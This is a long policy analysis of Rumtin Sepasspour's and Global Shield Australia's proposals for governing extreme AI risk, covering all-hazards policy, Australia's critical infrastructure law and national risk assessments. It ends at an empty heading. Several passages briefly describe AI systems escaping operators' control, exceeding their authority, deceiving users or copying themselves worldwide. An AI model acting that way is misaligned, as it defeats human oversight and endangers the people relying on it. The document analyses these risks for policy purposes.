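# Rumtin Sepasspour's proposals for how governments should handle extreme AI risk

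## Sepasspour's work and how its emphasis on AI changed after 2022

Rumtin Sepasspour is a policy researcher who works on how governments should deal with global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that seriously harms human civilisation across much of the world. Possible sources of such harm include AI, a large nuclear war, and a pandemic bad enough to bring down the world economy. He has worked in the Australian public service, at two research institutes and at an advocacy organisation called Global Shield. Over those years, AI went from a minor topic in policy papers on catastrophe to nearly the main one. It is hard to establish whether Sepasspour's own views changed in the same way.

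### Global catastrophic risk and extreme AI risk

Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ a little. The funder Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, describes it in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* as something that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale". Existential risk is a narrower, more severe category that usually means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

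Extreme AI risk is the part of global catastrophic risk that comes from the misuse, malfunction or loss of control of advanced AI. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions. For instance, a person with little technical skill might get a capable model to find an unknown flaw in a power grid's software and then write the code to exploit it.

An AI malfunction can cause harm without anyone intending it. If hospitals, banks and electricity companies all came to depend on models from the same few developers, a fault in one of those models would make them all fail at the same time. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) offers as a precedent the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a single faulty update disabled around 8.5 million Windows devices. That fault was in ordinary software, but a fault in a widely used AI model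 would spread in the same way.

Loss of control means that an AI system acting on its own pursues something its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. The same submission comes close to describing this when it warns that AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human supervision, could discover new vulnerabilities and make cyber attacks faster and larger.

In a survey by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, 272 AI experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10 per cent or more (University of Queensland, 2026). That figure is startling, but it deserves some discounting because people who become experts on AI risk presumably do so in part because they already think the risk is large. A catastrophic outcome in one of the survey's 24 categories also might not damage civilisation across much of the world.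 Even after heavy discounting, the remaining risk could be large enough that a government should investigate it.

### Sepasspour's roles

Before becoming a researcher, Sepasspour was an intelligence analyst in Australia's Department of Defence and a policy officer in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to *Rumtin Sepasspour*, his profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER lists him as a research affiliate and as the leader of a project, funded by the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, to build up the community of researchers who study existential and global catastrophic risk. He also sat on the board of the Commission for the Human Future, an Australian body. The profile is undated, so it does not show when his CSER affiliation began or whether it continues.

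Sepasspour's connection with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, goes back at least to 2021. GCRI tags two posts with his name. One presents a report on all-hazards policy, which uses the same institutions, laws and plans to try to prevent or prepare for many kinds of catastrophe. The other announces GCRI's 2021 fellows, twelve people the institute recognised for their work with it that year. The tag suggests that he was one of them.

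The GCR Policy project existed to get governments to act. Its mission statement, preserved in the P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy*, calls for major governments to have measures in place by 2030 to understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to global catastrophic risks. Sepasspour looked after the project's databases. The project overlapped with CSER's policy series, since CSER sent readers to the project's website for the details of that series.

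The public record of Sepasspour's later work, at Global Shield, is less complete. Funders' descriptions of the organisation do not name its founders or policy staff, or give the date he joined. Its positions are therefore best attributed to the organisation unless he signed them.

### The CSER policy series

CSER published the first part of its series on 13 August 2019, according to the date on the press notice *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019). The University of Cambridge credits the report to "researchers" at the centre, and CSER's summary for policy-makers has no byline. Sepasspour's affiliation and his part in GCR Policy make it plausible that he contributed to it, but the evidence doesn't confirm this, so the series counts here as CSER's work.

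Its diagnosis applies to government in general. Politicians think short-term because political systems give them few incentives to do otherwise. Officials are slow to pick up new issues, manage risk badly, lack technical expertise and suffer from what CSER calls a "failure of imagination". Many people who never worked in a ministry have made the same complaints, so the list may not come from Sepasspour's experience as a policy officer.

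The remedy comes in 59 options, which CSER groups under five headings:

- better risk management
- better decision-making about the future
- a fuller understanding of extreme risks taken together
- better futures analysis, which means the systematic study of emerging issues
- more scientific capability inside government

None of the five is about AI. They all concern understanding risk, because CSER planned to cover mitigation, preparation, response and communication in later instalments. CSER also stressed that officials could start at once, without waiting for deep political reform. Catherine Rhodes, then its executive director, thought Britain was ahead of its peers on national risk assessment and foresight but still needed new approaches.

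The summary lists five risks, each in a single phrase: environmental tipping points, biotechnology, pandemics, nuclear weapons, and "malicious or accidentally harmful use of artificial intelligence". The AI phrase describes people using AI maliciously or carelessly, which covers misuse and most malfunction. A system that escapes its operators' control fits awkwardly under "use", if at all.

CSER called the likelihood of a global catastrophe in the next 20 years uncertain and based its case on severity, arguing that if the harm could be that great, governments owe their citizens some effort to manage it. This is a sensible argument for looking into a risk, but a much weaker one for any particular way of spending money on it, because it applies equally to all five risks.

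### The databases of 2022

Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) collects "specific, feasible, and effective" recommendations that others have made in the field of existential risk studies. The release consisted of a list of 257 policy ideas and another of 338 academic articles and reports published since 2016. Officials and campaigners could use it to find out what researchers had proposed without reading several hundred papers.

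An economist asked on an online forum whether the research list could help identify rigorous empirical work. Sepasspour replied that it was probably too simple for that. He had sorted the entries by type of risk and relevance to policy because that was what he needed himself. As far as he remembered, few of the works were highly quantitative or mathematical.

In 2022, a government looking to the field for measured probabilities would have found mostly argument and case studies. The policy list had a related weakness. As readers pointed out at the time, nobody had ranked the ideas, so good ones were listed alongside poor ones.

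AI was one of several categories. GCR Policy gave access to the full policy list only on request, so an outsider cannot easily count how many of the 257 ideas concerned AI. A count would be useful, but it would mostly reflect how much researchers were writing about AI, since a fair catalogue includes their proposals whatever the compiler thinks of them.

### Global Shield's founding and funding

Global Shield is a lobbying organisation. In its entry on Idealist, a job site for charities, it describes itself as the first international advocacy organisation devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk, says it seeks policies addressing "all forms" of that risk, and gives its location as Washington, DC.

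Global Shield's exact founding date is unclear, but it was running by September 2024. *Reducing global risks*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $550,000 grant from six of the charity's members and its catastrophic risk fund. The money filled an urgent funding gap and let an existing team continue its work and launch Global Shield. In September 2024, Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress met people from the US emergency management agency FEMA and the think tank RAND. They discussed how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a US law that requires the federal government to assess such risks. According to Founders Pledge, Global Shield also worked with Congress to mandate a review of the plans for keeping the government running through a disaster.

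The largest sum came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years, with an initial focus on the United States and Australia. Good Ventures, which supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, records a single grant of $2.17 million for the same purpose. This was probably the first of the two, which would make the second $150,000. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Global Shield*, drawn from a site that compiles grant records, dates the larger total to February 2025. It also lists $424,000 in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had earlier backed Sepasspour's project at CSER. Together these gifts come to roughly $3.3 million.

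Much of the funding came from people with a particular interest in AI. Open Philanthropy cited its AI risk and biosecurity programmes when explaining its support, but it listed the whole $2.32 million under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the money for advocacy on every kind of catastrophe came from its AI budget.

The money paid for experienced lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)*, a record of US filings, lists a former chief of staff to a congressman and a former FEMA director of individual and community preparedness. The work has since spread beyond the first two countries. According to *Jobe Solomon*, a contributor profile from the British defence think tank RUSI, Solomon is a director of NATO policy at Global Shield and presses for enforceable resilience standards for NATO members.

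### Did the emphasis shift?

Measured by space alone, the shift towards AI looks enormous. CSER's 2019 summary had eight words on AI. Global Shield Australia's August 2025 submission opens with six technology trends and five strategic factors, and all six trends and four of the factors are about AI.

The count makes the claim look stronger than it is, though. The Australian government's cyber security consultation had asked which technological developments would shape the next few years, and almost anyone answering in 2025 would have talked about AI. CSER had chosen to ask how governments come to understand catastrophe in general, a question that didn't call for a focus on AI.

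AI now dominates Global Shield Australia's account of what might go wrong, but the remedies it proposes remain mostly general. Its submission makes eight recommendations on critical infrastructure. Three have AI in their headings, and only one of those is about AI alone. It calls for support for a domestic industry that would test and certify AI systems. Most of the rest concern powers that the Australian government already holds under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which places risk-management duties on the owners of essential assets.

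There is even less sign of AI work in the United States. Founders Pledge's account of Global Shield's early work in Washington covers a risk-management law and continuity plans, but does not mention AI. On the same page, Founders Pledge writes at length about its worries over an AI race between the great powers, so it had good reason to mention any AI work by a grantee. The omission is at least weak evidence that AI was not central to the American programme in 2024.

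The move from research towards legislation is much easier to see. In 2019 CSER offered governments options for understanding the risks better, in 2022 GCR Policy catalogued proposals, and by 2024 Global Shield was working with Congress on a mandate. This seems to reflect Sepasspour's change of job more than a change in views, since research centres write options papers and advocacy organisations lobby legislatures. The people behind GCR Policy already wanted governments to act, as its 2030 deadline shows.

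Political opportunity explains much of the rest of this shift. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and politicians and editors soon wanted to hear about AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), best known for warning about nuclear war, made AI the theme of its September 2023 magazine, and its editor had ChatGPT write the introduction.

Australian security circles were also putting more emphasis on AI. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar*, written as the country's 2024 intelligence review began, gives nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens a paragraph each, with probabilities, but AI only a sentence about extinction, with no figure. Yet two of the five subjects it recommends assessing first explicitly mention AI, and a third, advanced autonomous weapons, depends on it. Advocates for all-hazards policy therefore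 had good reason to talk about AI, whatever they privately thought of it, particularly when an AI programme was funding their work.

Anything Sepasspour signed alone on AI from 2023 onwards is better evidence of his own opinion than an organisation's answer to a consultation. The institutional texts do differ in one way that neither the consultation question nor his change of job fully explains. In 2019, CSER was concerned with the harmful use of AI. By 2025, Global Shield Australia wanted the government to follow, and where appropriate fund, research into AI that is provably aligned with human interests, and to plan for catastrophic incidents that AI makes possible. Sepasspour may have come to share this newer concern after 2022, or he may have held it all along while CSER's wording left it out.

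## All-hazards policy and the AI-specific measures added to it

Under his own name, Sepasspour has mainly argued that governments should stop treating each kind of catastrophe separately. He argues this in GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* and in two articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of them co-signed. AI is only one of the threats these pieces cover. The detailed proposals on AI come from Global Shield Australia, in submissions that do not name him.

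### Why treat catastrophes together?

Sepasspour argues that governments should design policy that works across all catastrophic risks. These risks have a lot in common and affect one another, so a measure against one often helps with others. But governments mostly make policy for one risk at a time, and so they miss chances to reduce several at once.

*A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) traces the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather to "common drivers like geopolitical competition, economic growth, and technological advancement". The clearest case is great-power rivalry, which gives states a reason to build more warheads and to rush AI models into use before anyone has tested them properly. Easing that rivalry would help with both problems.

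The claim about drivers fits the rest of his list less well. Geopolitical competition, growth and technology do not cause solar storms, though growth and technology have increased exposure to them by making societies depend on power grids that a storm can knock out. Economic growth is also such a broad driver that it's hard to see what a minister could do about it.

Sepasspour also thinks that the threats present "shared challenges and features" to whoever has to tackle them. This is the stronger half of the case. A severe pandemic, a nuclear exchange and a huge cyber attack have very different causes, but each could leave a government short of healthy staff, working telephones and ways to move food. Planning for each threat separately works badly when their effects overlap. If the health ministry's pandemic plan relies on the power staying on, and the energy department's blackout plan relies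 on its engineers being well, both plans fail when an attack on the grid comes during an outbreak.

AI makes it even harder to defend planning for each risk separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes how AI systems are entering biological research, cyber operations and nuclear stability, and changing how the risks in those fields interact. For example, a pathogen designed with an AI model's help could cause a pandemic, so it would be odd for the offices handling AI risk and pandemics to have no common plan.

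Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), whose first author used to run CSER, want governments to look for instruments that address several risks and drivers at once. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is also about governing the drivers of global catastrophe. This agreement is some evidence for the approach, but the field is small. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, for instance, paid for UNDRR's literature review and survey. Agreement from emergency managers who had never met these researchers would be stronger evidence.

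### What all-hazards measures look like

All-hazards measures exist for each of the four aims in the GCR Policy project's mission statement. For example, a national risk assessment helps a government understand its risks, continuity plans help it prepare, and crisis coordination helps it respond. Founders Pledge calls continuity plans the most critical cornerstone of national resilience and considers the current American plans outdated.

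General measures are scarcest for prevention. Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which countries would rapidly step up action once early warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. The idea is interesting, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a warning sign for each hazard, and the policy would then no longer be very general.

Governments still need measures against single hazards, because tools such as vaccines and arms control each address only one kind of threat. GCRI's criticism is that governments miss opportunities when they make policy only one risk at a time. Sepasspour's position seems to be that the shared system comes first, and specific measures address what it can't.

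His second article, written with Courtney Tee and published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), shifts the emphasis from how threats are connected to how governments manage them. According to its headline, global threats "shouldn't be managed separately". Sepasspour and Tee argue that "the slow, and at times boring work of risk governance" could decide whether people survive, and that global risk is becoming more likely and more deadly. If they are right, governments have more reason to do this work soon than they had in 2023, but only about as much reason as before to adopt any particular AI rule.

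### Which AI measures does a general system supply?

One way to sort the measures is by whether a government would want them if advanced AI did not exist. This test and the sorting below are not Sepasspour's, but they fit his distinction between shared and separate policy.

Plans for continuity of government, backup power, spare communications links, manual procedures for hospitals and a practised system for coordinating ministries in a crisis would all help in an AI catastrophe. For example, if a fault in a widely used model stopped hospitals from admitting patients, the paper forms that staff had prepared for a cyber attack would work just as well.

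Testing models for dangerous abilities, requiring developers to report incidents, and setting legal limits on training would serve no purpose in a world without advanced AI. A better emergency agency can't replace these measures. However well it runs its exercises, it would need access to a new model to find out that the model can help an amateur make a pathogen.

The general measures mostly reduce harm after an incident, while the AI-specific ones mostly make an incident less likely. How useful the general measures are therefore depends on the kind of AI risk. They help a lot with malfunction, which resembles other infrastructure failures, and a fair amount with misuse, since disease surveillance can catch an outbreak no matter who designed the germ. They help least with loss of control, because a capable system that is resisting its operators might keep causing harm while the government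 responds.

Infrastructure law falls between all-hazards policy and AI-specific measures. It is meant for every hazard but does little about AI unless lawmakers write AI into it, which Global Shield Australia has been urging the Australian government to do.

### Data centres under the SOCI Act

The SOCI Act applies to listed sectors and classes of asset. Owners of many of these assets must keep a risk management program, a plan for identifying the "material risks" to the asset and reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. The Act also sets rules for reporting cyber incidents, sets heavier cyber duties for a few "systems of national significance", and gives the government last-resort powers for the worst emergencies. Reforms in 2024 extended some of those powers from cyber incidents to all hazards.

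Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (December 2025) starts from the government's decision to manage AI through existing laws for each sector. Under that approach, the SOCI Act has to address most of the AI risk to infrastructure, and Global Shield Australia thinks it currently can't.

The first problem is which data centres the Act covers. Section 12F covers a data storage or processing asset only if its owner uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve government bodies or other critical infrastructure, and only if the service relates to "business critical data". Global Shield Australia gives the example of a Sydney data centre that trains an advanced model and later runs it for power grids, hospitals, banks, small businesses and the general public. During training, the main customer is the AI developer. Afterwards, the customers are so varied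 that infrastructure operators may never be the primary ones. Even if half the country's hospitals relied on the centre, it could stay outside the Act at both stages.

Global Shield Australia proposes dropping the customer test for these sites, so that any data centre that trains or serves general-purpose frontier models would count as critical infrastructure, whoever its customers are. The government could limit this rule by model size, computing power or the likely consequences of a failure, and could name the most important sites as systems of national significance.

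A second problem affects even the data centres that the Act already covers. The rules on material risks list events such as stoppages, loss of access and remote interference, but they do not obviously include loss of control of the model itself. An operator could comply with a plan that covers floods and intruders but never mentions the model. Global Shield Australia therefore wants new guidance or rules that make AI hazards count as material risks.

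This fix is limited because the company that owns a data centre often isn't the one that builds the model. The owner can usefully guard the building, protect the stored model from theft and cut the power. But it usually can't test whether the model deceives its users, so a duty to manage that risk would achieve little.

Perhaps for this reason, Global Shield Australia also proposes covering the models themselves. It describes four stages of reliance on AI. In the first, AI is an optional tool. In the last, it is as essential as electricity, with no ready substitute, and recovery takes weeks or months. It places Australia between the second stage, where businesses need AI to stay competitive, and the third, where AI is embedded in most infrastructure but people can recover from a failure in days. The Act would cover a model once its disruption would harm the country severely enough, based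 on factors such as how many essential services rely on it, how hard it is to replace, how long recovery would take and how bad an outage or malfunction would be.

Providers of covered models would then have to manage risks such as corrupted training data, hidden functions, theft of the model and loss of control. They would also have to notify the government when someone used their system to cause serious harm, for example in a cyber attack on Australian infrastructure.

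The list of hazards is good, but the trigger is a poor match for extreme AI risk. Three of the four signs measure how much people depend on a model, not how dangerous it is. A model that finished training last week has no customers, but it could be the most dangerous in the world if it can plan attacks that no earlier model could. Under the proposed test, it would become critical infrastructure only after hospitals had spent a year or two building it into their systems. The rule for data centres would cover some of that gap, but only for models trained or hosted in Australia.

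### The government's response

Jill Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) reports that most respondents thought the Act was unready for emerging threats, that the Act does not explicitly address AI, and that stakeholders broadly agreed on adding AI services to it. Global Shield Australia made one of the 50 public submissions. Rob Nicholls made the same complaint about AI services in his *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, so the finding should not be credited to any one group.

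Slay's recommendations are more cautious than the findings. She asks the Department of Home Affairs to lead an examination of AI, quantum computing, physical threats and the security of industrial control systems. Her list of possible additions to critical infrastructure includes space assets, energy systems, healthcare and food supply, but not AI. She does suggest that the duties on systems of national significance should cover all hazards, as Global Shield Australia had also asked. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the department accepted all six recommendations in principle.

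Global Shield Australia had less success with the rules for risk management programs, which the department was rewriting at the same time. The department proposed tougher rules for assets in energy, communications, water and transport, but left out data storage. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026) objected to this in February. By May there was an exposure draft, which still omitted data storage.

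The draft did address AI indirectly. It would require the covered owners to treat the deployment of "advanced, novel and emerging technologies", and the use of such technology against them, as material risks. A power company would therefore have to consider the AI it installs and the AI that attackers might use, while the data centre running the model would have no matching duty under the tougher rules. In its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026), Global Shield Australia pointed out that, read literally, the text treated new technology itself as something to minimise, even though companies often need it to replace vulnerable old systems. It proposed targeting only development, deployment or hosting that could damage the country's stability or security.

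It also proposed adding "a critical data storage or processing asset" to the list of assets under the tougher rules. That would be only a small improvement, because the Act defines the term using the old customer test. The imaginary data centre in Sydney would still not be covered, and covering it would require Parliament to amend the Act.

An amendment is possible. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments*, which ran in July 2026, promises to "modernise and refine sector and asset coverage", though its summary does not mention AI. Separately, the government announced in July mandatory national standards for large data centres and a new Office of AI to coordinate policy, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the Department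 of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls data centres "critical infrastructure for the modern economy". Most of its requirements for the sites concern energy, water and local communities, but it also proposes conditions for AI training. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists frontier model safety among the subjects of the consultation. The legislation is due in 2027, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026). Australia may end up regulating frontier AI mainly through a law written for AI, with the SOCI Act as a supplement.

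### Laws aimed at developers

California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI developers directly, described in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by the payments news site The Paypers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

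These laws apply before society depends on a model, which is their main advantage over the Australian proposal. They are still fairly lenient. The penalty for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Publishing a safety framework also doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, would go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).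 Anthropic has an interest in which rules its competitors face, but that isn't a reason to think outside testing is a bad idea.

Sepasspour does not appear to have published a view on any of these three. All-hazards policy gives him no reason to oppose them, since they do what a general system can't, but it also gives him no basis for choosing among them.

### Does AI need its own regime?

Some critics of the infrastructure approach would object that an Australian law can't reach the leading developers, which are mostly foreign. They are largely right about models trained abroad, but Global Shield Australia's proposed duties attach to the data centre, so they would apply to models trained in Australia "whether Australian or foreign developed". It also wants infrastructure owners to get help in mapping their AI supply chains, partly because a small number of foreign providers dominate them.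 The data-centre duties would not apply to a model trained in California and served to a Brisbane hospital from Oregon. Australia could refuse to let hospitals use such a model, or could put duties on anyone who sells it there, but it could not easily stop the training. Australians who worry about loss of control therefore have good reason to care about what California's lawmakers do.

Others worry that an official who is responsible for every catastrophe may do little about any of them. The Slay review offers some support for this, since its recommendation on AI also covered three other subjects and came with a long list of agencies to consult. Sepasspour and Tee's defence of boring governance suggests a reply, which is that institutions remain when public attention moves on. AI gets plenty of attention in 2026, as pandemics did in 2020, and an all-hazards office still has a job when interest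 in one hazard fades. That seems a good reason to have the office, but not a reason to leave it without AI specialists.

The most serious objection to all-hazards policy is that extreme AI risk has to be stopped at the developer, because afterwards nobody may be able to respond. If an AI system can outplan every government and has already copied itself around the world, a continuity plan won't help much. All-hazards policy includes prevention, so Sepasspour can agree that prevention should come first. But the preventive measures that matter most here are AI-specific, and his published case for all-hazards policy contains little about them.

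Still, the objection shows only that preparedness is not enough. Preparedness would be useless if every extreme AI scenario were unrecoverable, but that's much harder to believe. Suppose that a response could help only in scenarios that account for a fifth of the expected harm from AI, and that good preparation would halve the damage in those. Preparation would then remove a tenth of the expected harm, and the same plans could be used in the next pandemic. These numbers are invented, but someone who thinks preparation is pointless has to believe that the true share is very close to zero, rather than a fifth.

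Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to make resilience a higher priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, governments will usually have time to notice harm and limit it, and much of what Sepasspour recommends for other catastrophes will work for AI too. Resilience will help much less if AI systems start to act in the world faster than institutions can follow, and governments would then have to rely mostly on testing and on limits on training.

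## Putting frontier AI in a national risk assessment

How much a government should spend preparing for an AI catastrophe depends partly on how likely one is and how bad it would be, compared with a pandemic or a long blackout. A national risk assessment is where a government regularly tries to compare such risks. Global Shield Australia recommends the British assessment as a model for Australia, and Australian researchers have tried the British method on AI.

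### How the British assessment works

The British government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. The January 2025 edition covered 89 risks in nine themes. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios.

Each entry needs a scenario, because "cyber attack" alone is too vague to score. Officials then choose a reasonable worst case, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding "highly unlikely extremes". In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill.

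Officials next estimate how likely the scenario is over five years, or over two years for malicious threats, which change faster. They place the estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. They score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) by considering seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. The score mainly reflects the most severe consequences. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the results. The unknown pathogen gets a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and an impact score of 5.

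A good assessment also includes how strong the evidence is for each estimate. A 3 per cent chance calculated from a century of flood records deserves more trust than one guessed by a committee. Each risk also needs an owner who keeps its entry up to date and is accountable for it. Publishing the assessment lets hospitals and companies plan around the results, though the British government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

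### Where the register puts AI

Britain separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which do their damage over many years. It treats AI as chronic. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which officials assess by a different method from acute ones. AI as a whole therefore has no score that a minister could compare with a pandemic's.

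In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register, held by the science and technology department, included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The register's July edition still treats AI as a chronic risk.

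AI does enter the register indirectly. The official who owns an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. The new edition also adds an entry on "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two on data infrastructure. This indirect approach works reasonably well for misuse and malfunction. For example, the official who owns a cyber attack scenario can ask how much easier AI makes the attack. But it's hard to see which existing owner would take responsibility for loss of control, so that scenario could easily be forgotten.

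The reasonable worst case is also an awkward tool for extreme AI risk because it leaves out very unlikely extremes, which are the main concern of people worried about global catastrophe. Leaving them out is sensible for decisions such as how many sandbags a county should buy.

### What Sepasspour and Global Shield Australia ask for

Sepasspour's articles on all-hazards policy imply that a national risk assessment should show any causes and effects that threats share, not just rank the threats separately. This is an inference from his general argument. The detailed proposal is in Global Shield Australia's December 2025 submission on the SOCI Act.

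Global Shield Australia argues in its submission that each company can plan for problems at its own site, but only the national government can see how a failure in one sector would bring down others. Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre already publishes an annual risk review that ranks some threats, but no law requires a regular, forward-looking assessment. Global Shield Australia wants one called the National Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment.

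Global Shield Australia's draft clause 60A would require the Secretary of Home Affairs to produce the assessment at least every three years. The Secretary would have to judge the likelihood and impact of each material hazard and consider how assets, sectors and supply chains depend on one another. The minister would table the full text or a declassified version within 15 sitting days. Global Shield Australia also suggests requiring infrastructure owners to use the assessment as a reference for their mandatory risk plans. That would give the assessment more practical force than the British register has with most of its readers.

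The submission says the assessment should focus on systemic, catastrophic and cascading disruption, but its draft clause 60A asks for "all hazards and threats that pose a material risk". A department could satisfy that with a long list of routine hazards such as storms and burst pipes. The clause doesn't mention AI, set a time horizon or require a statement of confidence. It also covers only infrastructure, so the assessment would count staff shortages at power stations caused by an AI-designed pathogen but might not count the deaths. Australia would still need a broader national assessment to cover those.

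### The American law and RAND's attempt

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", a category that covers AI.

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA, must report to Congress on these threats. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences kept separate. It must include the same estimates for each major threat where that is "reasonably feasible and credible", along with a forecast of whether risk will rise or fall over ten years. The first report was due in December 2023, and a new one is due every ten years.

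The Act also requires federal agencies to add to their joint operational plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, they must assume that power, water and communications are down, state governments are barely working, and the military is too busy to help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its addition to the plans, but the Act sets no date for adding it, so the one-year period may never begin. It is unclear whether FEMA has finished either step.

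The government asked RAND to do the assessment, and Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues there reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, gives estimates where the researchers thought them feasible. A supervolcanic eruption of the largest class occurs about once every 15,000 years, and published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to above 80 per cent. The summary gives no figure for AI. It describes the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe as "deeply uncertain" and reports little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

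That was a fair description of the literature in 2024, because nobody had produced the numbers for a review to include. In its summary of ways to reduce each risk, RAND lists some means of response and recovery for the other five hazards, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war, but marks response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. This seems wrong, because backup power and paper records help whatever the cause, and uncertainty about the pathway makes such general measures more attractive.

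RAND also recommends making plans once assessments have adequate evidence, while adapting planning to uncertainties that can't be resolved. An official who followed only the first part of this advice would leave AI until last.

### Sixty-four experts try the British method

In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors ran an "AI Legislation Stress Test" that, unlike RAND's work, produced numerical estimates. Sepasspour was not among its named authors. According to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law considered five threats. They judged how likely each was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths or A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They also judged how severe the harm could be and whether existing government measures were adequate.

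| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm likely (55% chance or more) | Experts who expected high impact (41+ deaths or A$200m+) | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents doing their task badly | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents exceeding their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of openly released models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
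| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

Loss of control ranked as the least likely and the most severe. Its median impact was catastrophic, defined on this scale as more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a summary of the study, puts its likelihood at 10 to 20 per cent and calls it comparable to pandemics in the British assessment.

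I wouldn't lean on that comparison.

The British method scores likelihood and impact for the same scenario, so the pandemic's 5 to 25 per cent is the chance of that particular severe pandemic. The 10 to 20 per cent for AI is the chance of a loss of control that does at least moderate harm, so the chance of one that kills more than 1,000 people can't be higher and is probably lower.

Another problem is that the study used a five-year time horizon for everything, while the British use two years for malicious threats. The Strategist gives a likelihood of 40 to 50 per cent for access to dangerous capabilities, which includes help with building bioweapons. If the risk is the same each year, that becomes roughly 18 to 24 per cent over two years, and the threat drops out of the top likelihood band.

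Good Ancestors campaigns for stronger AI rules, and its experts were self-selected, so their answers deserve less weight, as do those in the University of Queensland survey. The impact scale also can't separate global catastrophes from much smaller disasters, since an accident that killed 1,100 people and the collapse of civilisation would both score 5. Still, the experts could answer the questions, and their answers distinguished between threats, so it is possible to score AI.

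### Scoring a failure of payment agents

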